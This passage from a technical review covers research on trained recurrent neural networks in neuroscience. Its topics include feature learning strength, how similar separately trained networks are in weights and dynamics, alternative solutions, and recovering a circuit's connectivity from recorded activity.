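The effective number of activity dimensions first rose with γ, then fell towards two. At intermediate values, the activity contained both chaotic fluctuations and the learned rhythm. Researchers therefore can't tell from low training error whether a network has learned a stable oscillation or only produced one correct cycle, but they can find out by running it for longer.

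### Which networks resemble motor cortex?

Clark and colleagues next used recordings from a macaque that made 27 different reaching movements, some of them around obstacles. For each combination of g and γ, they trained five networks of 1,024 units to reproduce the electrical activity of eight muscles. The inputs were a cue to hold still and six signals derived from the monkey's brain activity before it moved.

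All the combinations reproduced the muscle activity accurately, although the error was somewhat higher when both g and γ were small. Clark and colleagues compared the networks with motor and premotor cortex using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which subtracts the means from two correlation matrices and calculates the cosine similarity between them. The comparison covered the period from 400 milliseconds before movement began to 400 milliseconds after.

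Reservoir networks matched the brain recordings poorly. Similarity rose sharply as γ increased from zero, and for most gains above 1 it peaked when γ was around 0.1, then declined. A second similarity measure showed a broadly similar pattern, but the size of the decline depended on the measure. The improvement over reservoir networks is therefore better established than the exact location of the peak.

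Individual units followed the same trend. Clark and colleagues used the participation ratio to measure how much each unit's response varied across the 27 reaches. At small γ, many units responded almost identically to every reach, especially when the gain was 1 or less. Intermediate values of γ gave a distribution closer to that of the recorded neurons. At the largest values of γ and gains above 1, responses varied more than those of the recorded neurons.

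The networks that matched best still had mostly random weights, with a small amount of learned structure. Deleting an eigenvalue outside the random disc could substantially increase the muscle error, while deleting one inside it had almost no effect.

This is evidence about how much structure motor cortex might contain, but not about its particular connections, because CKA compares correlation functions, which networks with different weights can share. The test also involved only one monkey and one family of networks. Qian and Pehlevan found that a model of mouse premotor cortex best reproduced certain features of recorded activity when they combined resistance to noise with moderately low activity. Varying γ is only one way to search for networks that resemble the brain, and a good match doesn't rule out solutions from another family.

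### Is the random part idle?

Earlier work also described trained weights as a random part plus a small structured change. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, wrote the trained matrix as W = W₀ + ΔW, where W₀ contains the random initial weights and ΔW the changes made by training. They trained 256-unit networks on a flip-flop task, a context-dependent decision task, and a task that required comparing two pulses separated by a delay.

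Although gradient descent could change every weight independently, ΔW was approximately low-rank. Schuessler and colleagues replaced ΔW with approximations of increasing rank while keeping W₀, and a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to reduce the loss below 5 percent of its initial value. Their analysis of a linear network explains the low rank. Gradient descent first builds a rank-one change from the input and readout vectors, which can solve a simple task before other components grow.

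Shuffling the entries of the starting weights W₀ while keeping the learned change ΔW made performance much worse, unless the starting weights were very weak. In the linear model, W₀ determines the directions in which ΔW grows and amplifies its effect. For a gain of 0.6, a first-order calculation predicts that shuffling W₀ would reduce the output to about 41 percent of its target. A learned ΔW therefore can't simply be moved to another network, even one whose random weights have the same statistics.

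A two-layer network trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews showed a similar pattern. A rank-10 approximation of the weight changes preserved its accuracy as long as the initial weights were left unchanged. Approximating the entire weight matrices required more than half the full rank of 256.

Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, studied a more demanding task, in which a simulated animal had to track its position from its speed and stop in a reward zone. They split the trained recurrent matrix into rank-one components, ordered from strongest to weakest. The first five components were enough to earn more than 75 percent of the rewards, but earning more than 99 percent required at least 224. Accurate stopping at unfamiliar speeds required more than 128 components.

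The weaker components corrected errors in the position estimate. When Hawes and Nolan briefly changed the speed input, the full network's estimate became wrong but recovered at the next time step. The estimate did not recover if they kept only the two strongest components. Removing the weaker components' connections to either of those two also eliminated rewards on trials without a visual cue.

This shows that weak, high-rank connectivity can matter, but not whether the useful part came from W₀ or from training, because Hawes and Nolan truncated the whole matrix. A more direct test would keep W₀ intact and truncate only ΔW, as Schuessler and colleagues did. Clark and colleagues' deletions also don't show that the random part is dispensable, because they removed eigenvalues one at a time, and many weak components could still matter together.

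### When the theory applies

The mean-field results are exact only as the number of units approaches infinity. In smaller networks, chance differences affect the population dynamics as well as the individual units. Huang and colleagues measured how γ and network size affect this variation. Clark and colleagues speculate that such chance differences are small in the human cortex, where a neuron receives roughly 10,000 inputs. They suggest that people's brains may instead differ in how much learning has restructured their connections.

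The results also depend on how the weights are scaled. Clark and colleagues' Gibbs distribution starts from independent random weights of a fixed typical size, so a large random part is built into the theory, but Qian and Pehlevan's linear networks started with very small weights and ended close to rank one. Real circuits may not start from independent weights. In *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025) analysed the wiring of 18,028 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and found that connection strength was concentrated in far fewer components than in a random matrix of the same size (a normalised participation ratio of 0.18, compared with 0.5).

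The Gibbs distribution describes training that has reached equilibrium. Ordinary training usually adds no noise to the weights and stops before equilibrium, so the final weights may still depend on their starting values and the path training took. Clark and colleagues could not solve the equilibrium equations numerically for the macaque task, so they drew their conclusions about motor cortex from simulated networks.

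## Training many networks on the same task: how far weights and dynamics vary

The theory of large networks predicts that networks trained in the same way will share population dynamics but not individual weights. Real networks are finite, and researchers can measure how much they vary by training many of them from different random starts.

Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 tanh networks on four tasks. In the flip-flop task, the network stores the latest pulse on each channel. In delayed discrimination, it receives two pulses separated by a delay and signals which was larger. In sine wave generation, it produces a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. In path integration, it receives the direction and speed of a movement and tracks the resulting position.

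The study had 68 conditions, each with 50 networks that started from different random weights. Fifteen conditions varied task difficulty, 15 the feature learning strength γ, 12 the number of units, and 26 the strength of a penalty on the weights. The standard network had 128 units. Training stopped at an error close to the lowest achievable, so the networks in a condition had learned the task about equally well.

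### Three measures of variation

To compare behaviour, Huang and colleagues tested the networks on trials longer than any in training. They doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the trial length in the other tasks, then measured the spread of errors across the 50 networks. A small spread doesn't guarantee similar outputs, because two networks can make equally large errors in different directions.

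To compare dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), the comparison of fitted linear rules described earlier. For each network, they joined every state to its states up to 20 or 30 steps earlier, depending on the task, and fitted a matrix A that predicts the next of these long lists from the current one. The distance between two networks is then

d = min ‖A₁ − QA₂Q⁻¹‖, over all rotations and reflections Q

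The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If one network has two patterns of activity that shrink to 0.9 and 0.5 of their size at each step, and another has the same two patterns on swapped axes, the distance between them is zero. If both patterns in the second network shrink to 0.9 instead, the distance is 0.4.

To compare the weights of two networks, Huang and colleagues renumbered the units of one to bring its recurrent matrix as close as possible to the other's, then took the Frobenius norm of the remaining difference. A network of 128 units has about 10²¹⁵ possible numberings, too many to check, so they improved the matching step by step from several random starting points. The distance they found may therefore be larger than the true minimum.

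### What made networks more or less alike

| As this increases | Dynamics | Weight matrices | Errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Further apart | More alike |
| Feature learning strength (γ) | More alike | Further apart | More varied |
| Number of units | More alike | Closer together | More alike |
| Low-rank or sparsity penalty | More alike | Closer together | More alike |

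Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding independent channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring an additional output. In delayed discrimination, for example, some networks had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. Networks that reported only the sign moved to one of a few separate resting states after the second pulse. Networks that also reported the size developed a line of states that encoded it, and their dynamics varied less from one network to another.

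Harder tasks also led to stronger feature learning, because random activity was no longer enough to produce the output. Huang and colleagues separated the two influences by varying γ directly while keeping the task the same. Networks with small γ kept much of the idiosyncratic activity produced by their random starting weights, while networks with large γ developed similar dynamics. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary networks when they scaled the output and the learning rate together.

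Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more alike on normal trials, but it made their errors on longer trials more varied. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks overfit the training task and become sensitive to small departures from it. Whatever the cause, similar activity during training is weak evidence that two networks will behave alike under other conditions.

Increasing the number of units usually weakens feature learning, so Huang and colleagues kept γ at 1 while they varied network size. Larger networks were more alike on all three measures. The same was true of standard networks without this control, except on the flip-flop task, where the widest networks learned features weakly and their dynamics varied more.

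An early draft of the study reported almost the opposite, that larger networks had more varied dynamics and weights. The control for feature learning probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, since the final study found a similar trend on the other tasks without that control. The draft also reported that delay length made no difference, whereas the final version reports that longer delays made dynamics more alike. The effects of network size and delay length therefore seem less certain than the effect of adding channels, which was consistent across versions.

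The last set of conditions added a penalty to the loss. The low-rank penalty favoured weight matrices with a few dominant components, and the sparsity penalty pushed individual weights towards zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that both penalties remove features the task doesn't need, including some of the differences between networks left over from random initialisation.

### The contravariance principle

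Huang and colleagues present their results as support for the contravariance principle, which Cao and Yamins discussed in 2024. It holds that harder tasks put tighter constraints on the systems that solve them. For instance, a network that can perform a three-channel flip-flop task can also perform the one-channel version if two channels are ignored, but most solutions to the one-channel task can't handle three. The results for dynamics fit this reasoning.

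The weights were further apart on harder tasks, but that doesn't contradict the principle, because a smaller set of solutions can be more spread out. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 10 is a solution. Two solutions picked at random are 3.3 apart on average. If a harder task rules out every point except the two ends, the average distance rises to 5.

Huang and colleagues propose an explanation based on intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of weight-space dimensions needed to find a solution. They suggest that harder tasks have a higher intrinsic dimension, so each solution occupies a thinner slice of a larger space and the solutions lie further apart. This is a hypothesis, and the distances may have a simpler explanation.

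### Are the weights less alike, or only larger?

The Frobenius distance between two weight matrices depends on the size of the weights as well as their pattern. If the matrices are unrelated and have the same norm, the distance is about √2 times that norm, so doubling every weight in both matrices doubles the distance.

Two networks of 128 units with the usual random starting weights each have a weight matrix with a norm of about 6.5, and the distance between the matrices is about 9.2 before any renumbering of the units. If training adds a change with a norm of 5 to each matrix, and the two changes have a correlation of 0.5, the distance rises to about 10.5. The matrices are then further apart even though their patterns of wiring are more alike, with the correlation between the full matrices rising from 0 to about 0.18.

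Huang and colleagues found that networks moved further from their starting weights on harder tasks and at larger γ, and they use this to explain why the final weights were more dispersed. But they don't report checking whether the dispersion still increases after allowing for the overall size of the weights, so larger weights could account for some of the increase.

Both penalties tend to shrink weights, which reduces the distance between any two weight matrices even if their patterns of connections are no more alike. A sparsity penalty also pushes many entries close to zero in both networks, so the matrices can lack many of the same connections even if none of the remaining ones are similar.

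Sign flips are another difficulty. Flipping a tanh unit's sign leaves the network's input-output map unchanged, but Huang and colleagues report no matching that allows for it. For example, the reciprocal two-unit circuit from the uniqueness section has self-connections of 0.5 and connections of 0.3 between its units. Flipping one unit changes only the 0.3s, which become −0.3. Each matrix has a norm of about 0.82, counting all four entries, yet the two are about 0.85 apart, and renumbering the units doesn't reduce that distance.

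In a large network, flipping the signs of half the units reverses the sign of about half the weights. Before any renumbering, the flipped copy is then as far from the original as an unrelated matrix with the same norm. Training is equally likely to reach either version because the random starting weights are symmetric around zero. Omitting sign flips can therefore hide a circuit that two networks share, and the distance between them is overestimated by an amount that grows with the size of the learned weights. A search that also chose the better sign for each matched unit would help show how much of the measured distance comes from sign flips.

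Comparisons between network sizes depend on how one normalises the distance. Huang and colleagues divide it by the number of parameters, but acknowledge in an appendix that there is no obvious way to normalise across sizes. The table gives distances normalised this way for pairs of untrained, unrelated matrices with weights of the usual starting size, before any renumbering.

| Units | Distance | Distance divided by number of weights | Distance divided by norm of one matrix |
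|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.5 | 0.00159 | 1.41 |
| 128 | 9.2 | 0.00056 | 1.41 |
| 256 | 13.1 | 0.00020 | 1.41 |

No weight matrix resembles any other, but dividing the distance between matrices by the number of weights makes the larger networks look eight times closer together. The raw distance makes them look farther apart. Only dividing by the norm shows that the matrices are equally unrelated at every size. Renumbering the units would shorten all these distances somewhat, but not enough to change this conclusion.

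So all four weight results go in the direction one would expect from weight size or normalisation alone. This doesn't prove that the matrices were equally unrelated in every condition. The results don't establish that harder tasks make patterns of wiring less alike, but they do show that networks with more similar dynamics can lie further apart in weight space, so similar dynamics can't be used as evidence of similar weights.

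### Tasks with one kind of solution, and tasks with several

The finding that harder tasks produce more similar dynamics helps explain an older disagreement. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks on a few standard tasks, varying the architecture and training settings. They concluded that the geometry of the activity varied considerably between architectures, but the arrangement of fixed points and the computation were largely universal.

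Two years later, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*. They first trained a network of two tanh units and four weights. Its state started at (1, 0) and had to reach (0, 1) ten time constants later. Training from 10,000 random initializations produced qualitatively different solutions. Some networks settled near the target, some circled past it repeatedly, and others passed through it once before their activity faded.

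They also analysed a linear version in which the network has only two steps to reach the target. If W has rows (a, b) and (c, d), it succeeds whenever

a² + bc = 0 and c(a + d) = 1

These four matrices all satisfy both equations.

| Rows of W | Step 1 | Step 2 (target) | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | Stays at the target |
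| (0, 0), (4, 0.25) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | (0, 0.25) | (0, 0.06) | Fades |
| (1, −1), (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | Repeats every six steps |
| (0, 0), (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | Alternates |

Raising c smoothly from 1 to 4 while keeping d equal to 1/c turns the first matrix into the second. Every matrix along the way performs the task perfectly, but the activity changes from persistent to fading. No continuous path of perfect solutions connects the last matrix to those with positive c, because its c is negative and the second equation can't hold when c is zero. The original tanh network also has connected families of solutions within which the dynamics vary, as well as sets of solutions that are disconnected from each other. Which solution a network reaches depends largely on its starting weights.

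Turner and colleagues then trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks, using the same training settings throughout. They ran each network well beyond the end of its trials, merged trajectories that converged, and reduced the result to a small graph. They counted networks with the same graph as one type of solution.

| Task | What the network must do | Most common types of solution |
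|---|---|---|
| Interval reproduction | Wait as long after a second pulse as the time between the two pulses, then respond | Four types covered 93 percent of networks |
| Interval discrimination | Report which of two intervals was longer | Four types covered 88 percent |
| Delayed discrimination | Report which of two pulses was larger | Eight types covered 69 percent |

In interval reproduction, one network's activity followed different paths during the two intervals, while another network used the same path for both. In the second network, the first pulse placed the state at the start of the path, which acted as a long countdown, and the second pulse moved it back to an earlier point. If the second pulse came much later than in training, the countdown ran out and the network responded before the pulse arrived. In delayed discrimination, some networks stored the first pulse in nearly motionless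 states and others in continuing oscillations.

A classifier predicted the networks' type from their activity on ordinary trials better than chance, but not perfectly. In interval reproduction, for example, it confused the two most common types, which behave similarly until after the response. This supports testing networks outside their training conditions, as Huang and colleagues did with longer trials.

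Turner and colleagues also examined context-dependent integration, for which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found a universal solution. In this task, the network receives two streams of input and must keep a running total of whichever one a cue selects. Every network developed an approximate line attractor, consistent with the earlier finding. But the networks' errors on unusual inputs varied considerably, even among those with very low training error.

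The two studies therefore disagree mostly because they used different tasks. Turner and colleagues conjecture that tasks requiring an informative output at every moment constrain the dynamics more than tasks requiring one response at the end. Huang and colleagues' early draft fits this conjecture, since dynamics varied least in the flip-flop and path integration tasks, which require continuous output, and most in delayed discrimination. But the draft used different DSA settings for different tasks, so its comparisons across tasks are weaker than those within a single task.

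### Solutions that ordinary training doesn't find

Even when every trained network has the same dynamics, other solutions may exist. Gradient descent tends to find simple arrangements of attractors, a tendency called simplicity bias. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, developed a way to search for others.

They first train a reference network normally. They then train a second network on the same task while penalising it if its activity can predict the reference network's activity. The measure of prediction is

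r² = 1 − min ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖², over all matrices M

where X contains the new network's firing rates and Y the reference network's. If r² is 1, every reference unit's activity is a weighted sum of the new units' activities. If it is 0, no such sums explain any of the reference activity. A third network receives a penalty for predicting either of the first two, and the process can continue.

Qian and Pehlevan exclude from the penalty the part of the activity that the readout uses, because both networks must produce the same output. They penalise how well the new network's activity predicts the reference network's activity, rather than the reverse. With the reverse penalty, the new network could keep a copy of the old solution and lower the penalty by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity.

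For comparison, 40 ordinary networks were trained on each of three tasks, with ten random starts at each of four initial weight scales. Unlike the penalised networks, all the ordinary networks found the familiar solution to their task.

| Task | Ordinary networks | First penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | A line attractor for each context | Oscillations, with no line of resting states storing the total |
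| Three-channel flip-flop | Eight stable fixed points at the corners of a cube | Oscillations, with no stable fixed points for the outputs |
| Remembering an angle through a delay | A ring of resting states | A rotating pattern that preserves the order of the angles |

In the memory task, the direction of activity that encoded the angle rotated throughout the delay, so a decoder fitted at one moment would fail later even though the network still held the information. Qian and Pehlevan note that memory activity recorded in animals also changes over time, and that attractor solutions may not match it. In context-dependent integration, however, ordinary networks encoded the variables more like recorded neurons did.

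Ordinary networks usually performed better than the penalised networks under the conditions used in training, and the penalised networks made small but visible errors on the flip-flop task. When both the noise and the share of the trial spent remembering were high, the first penalised network remembered angles significantly better than ordinary networks, but it did worse when that share was low. The second penalised network never outperformed the ordinary networks on this task and had probably learned it less well. Some of the difference in dynamics may therefore result from less accurate solutions, although the advantages under noise make this unlikely to explain all of it.

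These results also qualify the contravariance principle as applied to the flip-flop task. Ordinary training reliably produces the same cube of attractors, but other dynamics can perform nearly as well. The task limits the possible solutions, but which one a network reaches also depends on how it is trained.

### Shared features within varied solutions

Nearly all networks trained on a task can share some features of a solution while differing in others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) examines networks that learn to switch between rhythms in four frequency bands, named after the theta, alpha, beta and gamma bands of brain activity. The networks also learn a time constant for each unit.

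The units that produced theta, the slowest rhythm, remained relatively independent of the others in most training runs. Units with a wide range of time constants contributed to theta, while fast units mainly produced beta and gamma. The relations among the units that produced alpha, beta and gamma varied from run to run. Only the separation of theta was consistent, but someone who trained a single network could have reported the other relations as part of the mechanism too.

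Repeated training is good at exposing such accidents, but the number of runs limits how rare a solution it can detect. If a type of solution appears in 2 percent of runs, there is about a 36 percent chance that none of 50 trained networks will have it. If a type never appears in 400 runs, we can be 95 percent confident that its frequency is below about 0.75 percent.

That frequency applies only to the training procedure used. One solution to the interval reproduction task appeared in none of Turner and colleagues' 400 standard networks but was the most common among gated recurrent units, a kind of RNN that learns when to update its state. Training thousands more standard networks might never have shown how easily gated recurrent units learn this solution.

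Training many networks can therefore help estimate which solutions a procedure tends to find, but it can't map the full set. With the penalty method, one successful network proves that an alternative exists but doesn't show how common it is. The solutions that training misses matter for neuroscience because animals don't necessarily learn by gradient descent. Qian and Pehlevan cite Pagan and colleagues (2025), who trained a large population of networks on context-dependent decisions and found that the networks occupied only one corner of the solution space compatible with neural data.

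## Trying to recover a known network from its activity

To infer a circuit's wiring, neuroscientists often fit an RNN to recordings of the circuit's activity and study the fitted network in place of the circuit. They cannot check the result because the circuit's true weights are unknown.

A teacher-student test removes this difficulty. Researchers choose the weights of one network, the teacher, and record its activity. They then fit a second network, the student, to the recording and compare the two networks. *JEDI*, for example, uses a chaotic RNN as the teacher, and the tests of Connector on simulated networks followed the same logic. Researchers can also change one condition at a time, such as the share of units they record, to see when recovery fails.

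A student can fail to recover the teacher's weights for two reasons. The recording may not contain enough information, because a teacher with different weights would have produced the same recording, and then no fitting method can succeed. Or the recording may contain enough information but the fitting method may use it poorly, for instance because the student cannot represent the teacher's dynamics, in which case a better method would help.

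### Recovery with every unit recorded

Under good conditions, recovery can be almost perfect. In *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions underlying the activity*, Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 to 8,000 neurons and gave the student the activity of every neuron. The student learned the weight matrix and the functions that describe how neurons' activity decays and how they send signals. From 100,000 time points, it recovered the million weights of a 1,000-neuron network with an R² of 1.00, so the fitted weights accounted for essentially all the variation in the true ones. About 20,000 time points would have been enough. In a noisy network of 8,000 neurons, the student recovered all 64 million weights equally well.

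Learning the signalling function adds another ambiguity, because reversing the sign of this function and of every weight would leave the student's predictions unchanged. Allier and colleagues prevented this reversal by penalising functions that fall as activity rises.

Recovery also depended on the student being flexible enough to match the teacher, which had four types of neuron. When Allier and colleagues forced all neurons to share one update function, R² for the weights fell to 0.92 and long-range predictions became much worse. Even the best student predicted activity well for only about 400 time points (R² of 0.94). By 800 time points, small errors had accumulated and R² was 0.36, so a poor long-range prediction doesn't prove that the weights are wrong.

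### Two integrators that look alike after fitting

Qian and colleagues recorded only a small part of each of their two teacher networks. The teachers were larger versions of the linear networks compared in the first section, a line attractor with symmetric weights and a feedforward chain. Both kept a running total of an input signal. No pattern of activity in the chain sustained itself, so the chain's memory could last only for a time roughly proportional to the number of patterns.

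Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of each teacher's units and fitted a linear student model with five latent variables to each recording. Both students matched their recordings closely. To classify the students, Qian and colleagues converted each eigenvalue into a time constant and calculated a line attractor score, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ is the longest time constant and τ₂ the next longest. A score above 1 means that the slowest pattern lasts more than twice as long as any other, and earlier researchers had accepted this as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest patterns lasted more than 64 times as long as any other, although the chain had no such pattern.

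Five latent variables are too few to form a long chain, so the student can produce slow activity only through a large eigenvalue. This mistake is more likely because researchers often choose the smallest number of latent variables that captures most of the variance, which would have been at most two in these two examples. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also cautions that how well a model reconstructs neural activity can be an unreliable guide to its dynamics.

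To study the error mathematically, Qian and colleagues turned to linear teachers whose units all receive independent noise of equal strength. With an unlimited recording, the student's fitted matrix is

Â = P B S Pᵀ (P S Pᵀ + ρI)⁻¹

Here B is the teacher's weight matrix, S is the covariance of the teacher's activity, P selects the recorded units, and ρ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the experimenter records every unit, P is the identity matrix, and as ρ approaches zero the formula becomes BSS⁻¹ = B, so the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly. S has an inverse because the noise pushes activity in every direction.

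### A two-unit example

Suppose the teacher has two units. Unit 2 drives unit 1 with strength b, and there are no other connections, so B has rows (0, b) and (0, 0). With noise of strength 1 and time measured in units of τ, the covariances are

S₂₂ = 1/2, S₁₂ = b/4, S₁₁ = 1/2 + b²/4

An experimenter records only unit 1 and fits a student with one unit. Without a penalty on the weights, the formula divides the first entry of BS, which is b × b/4, by S₁₁. The student's self-connection is therefore

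â = (b²/4) / (1/2 + b²/4) = b²/(2 + b²)

The student's time constant is 1/(1 − â), or 1 + b²/2.

| Strength of the connection from unit 2 to unit 1 (b) | Fitted self-connection of unit 1 | Apparent time constant | True time constant of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 51 | 1 |

When b is 4, unit 1 seems to excite itself strongly and to have a memory nine times longer than its real one, although the teacher contains no feedback. This happens because unit 2's activity persists for a while, so when unit 1 is active, unit 2 is probably still driving it. The student model represents this input as a connection from unit 1 to itself. The accompanying slides call this a "spurious autapse" (an autapse is a neuron's connection to itself). The error does not depend on the sign of b, so even an inhibitory input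 from unit 2 makes unit 1 appear to excite itself.

The same thing happens in longer chains. If the number of recorded units stays fixed while the hidden part of the chain grows, the recorded unit that receives the hidden input develops a self-connection close to 1. The student's largest eigenvalue approaches 1 and the others approach zero, a pattern characteristic of a line attractor.

The error depends on the kind of teacher. Qian and colleagues prove that if the teacher's matrix is normal, meaning that its eigenvectors are mutually perpendicular, the real parts of the student's eigenvalues stay within the teacher's range. A symmetric line attractor therefore still looks like one when the experimenter records only 5 percent of its units. The false memories come from non-normal teachers, such as chains and certain low-rank networks. One rank-two teacher, whose eigenvalues were all zero,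 produced a student with a line attractor, and a similar rank-three teacher produced one with a plane of slowly changing states. So if a fitted network has a line attractor, the circuit might have one too, or it might be a chain.

With tanh units, the student's eigenvalues can exceed 1 because the nonlinearity keeps activity bounded. Students of low-rank teachers then developed limit cycles and stable fixed points that the teachers lacked. Qian and colleagues found mismatched attractors with several standard fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, so the problem is not limited to their formula.

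### Wrong models and missing information

The two-unit example contains both kinds of failure. The ninefold memory arises because the student has only one unit. In the recording, unit 1's activity has a correlation of 0.18 with its own activity three time constants later, but the student predicts 0.72. An experimenter could notice this mismatch and try a student with two units, which can match the recording exactly.

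A two-unit student would still not determine whether the circuit has feedback. Suppose a second teacher also has a connection of 4 from unit 2 to unit 1, but unit 1 inhibits unit 2 with weight −1. Unit 1 also inhibits itself with weight −2, and unit 2 excites itself with weight 2. Under noise, unit 1's activity has the same statistics in both teachers, however long the recording. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, so a student fitted to the recording can recover the true time constants, but not whether the circuit is feedforward or has a feedback loop.

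A brief push to unit 1 would distinguish them. The table gives unit 1's average response to a push of size 1.

| Network | After one time constant | After three time constants |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward teacher | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Teacher with feedback | −0.37 | −0.25 |
| One-unit student | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Adding hidden units to a student network therefore helps only if the recorded activity constrains them. In Qian and colleagues' nonlinear tests, students with extra hidden units still developed false attractors.

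Hidden neurons also distort the apparent connections between recorded ones. In *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2018) derived an approximate formula for spiking networks, in which the measured effect of one neuron on another equals the true connection plus a contribution from every path between them through hidden neurons. Each contribution is the product of the connections along the path and the responsiveness of the neurons on it.

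For example, suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with strength 0.5. Neuron 1 also excites a hidden neuron with strength 0.8, and the hidden neuron inhibits neuron 2 with strength 0.9. If the hidden neuron passes on its input at full strength, the hidden path contributes 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.72. The total measured effect is then 0.5 − 0.72 = −0.22, so the excitatory connection from neuron 1 to neuron 2 looks inhibitory.

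Brinkman and colleagues assumed that the experimenter measures these effects without error, so a better estimator would not remove the distortion. They also found a three-neuron circuit and a four-neuron circuit that produce nearly identical effects between the two recorded neurons. In a random network of N neurons, the distortion is small if connection strengths shrink in proportion to 1/N, but it can be as large as the connections themselves if the strengths shrink in proportion to 1/√N, as experiments suggest they do.

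### Errors that remain when every neuron is recorded

Recording every neuron removes the problem of hidden paths, but inference can still fail. Das and Fiete showed this in 2020 with simulated neurons on a ring, each connected to its neighbours in the same pattern. They scaled all the recurrent weights together without changing the layout. With weak weights, the network mostly followed its input; with medium weights, it amplified the input; and with strong weights, it sustained activity as a memory.

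When the network's weights were strong, the tested methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this bias persists even with "unlimited data from every cell in the circuit". The bias arises because the model that the inference method assumes doesn't match the network's real dynamics.

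This is consistent with Qian and colleagues' proof that a student recovers a fully recorded teacher, because their student followed the same equation as its teacher, while Allier and colleagues' student learned the form of the equation from the data. Strong recurrence seems to make a mismatch between the student's and teacher's equations more harmful because many neurons rise and fall together. Almost any of them can then predict a given neuron's activity, so a small error in the student's equation can lead it to attribute the influence to the wrong neuron.

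A mismatch between the fitted model and the network does not always create false connections. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, analysed fitting a linear model to a tanh network. If the activity is Gaussian and independent of the input, the fit multiplies each unit's outgoing weights by the average slope of its tanh curve. This factor is roughly 0.7 when the unit's activity has a standard deviation of 0.8. The fitted weights are too small, but a connection of zero remains zero. The Gaussian assumption probably fails for a ring network in its memory regime, because its activity gathers into localised patterns.

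Das and Fiete proposed recording the network while it is far from its usual activity. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) describes the procedure as applying a simple suppressive input and then measuring the activity. They say that with enough of these data, a simple correlation-based method could do much better than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. This is evidence that the ordinary recordings, as well as the model, were part of the problem.

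### Which activity permits recovery

Simeon's experiments show that even a complete recording can fail to reveal a network's weights if its activity isn't varied enough. The networks had 12 units and were driven by internal pattern generators. Simeon estimated the weights from covariances, which can be collected over several sessions that each cover a different subset of units. Error was measured as the distance between the true and fitted matrices divided by the number of units, and a chance estimate had an error of about 0.54.

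When Simeon recorded two-thirds or all of the units without stimulating them, the error exceeded 4, far worse than chance. The pattern generators had moved the activity in too few directions, so inverting its covariance matrix greatly magnified small errors. Moderate random stimulation reduced the error to about 0.03, but very strong stimulation increased it again. When only a third of the units were recorded in each session, stimulation had much less effect on the error. In a separate experiment, recording a third of the units per session made the error about three times as large as recording all of them.

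Random background noise can provide some of the same variety. In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) simulated cultures of 512 spiking neurons in 64 connected modules. They varied the noise and the strength of excitatory connections, then inferred links with generalised transfer entropy, which measures how much one neuron's past activity helps predict another's.

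When excitation was strong and noise was weak, the neurons fired in synchronised bursts, which made direct and indirect influences hard to separate. When noise dominated, the connections had little effect on the activity. Recovery was generally best between these extremes, where the population also produced the widest variety of activity levels. The link between varied activity and good recovery was weak in highly modular networks, so varied activity is not a reliable sign that the inferred connections are right.

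Even under the best conditions, only about half of the inferred links existed. That is far better than guessing, since only 1 to 4 percent of possible connections were real, but a circuit diagram drawn from those links would be very misleading. Barjuan and colleagues used only one inference method, so we can't tell from their results how much of the error came from the activity and how much from the method. Allier and colleagues' near-perfect recovery suggests that a detailed model of the dynamics can help greatly, although their student received continuous activity instead of spikes.

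### A simulated zebrafish

In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) ran a more realistic test on a simulated larval zebrafish that sees moving patterns and swims in response. They recorded all 36 units of its visual and movement circuit. A large language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs to predict the activity, and the search kept those with the lowest error. They trained the programs on three visual conditions and held back a fourth.

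The best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but its wiring was wrong. In the real circuit, an early visual area drives a later one, whose units are not connected to each other. The program's wiring largely left out the input from the early area and included false recurrent connections within the later one. The program's predictions also became much worse in the held-back condition.

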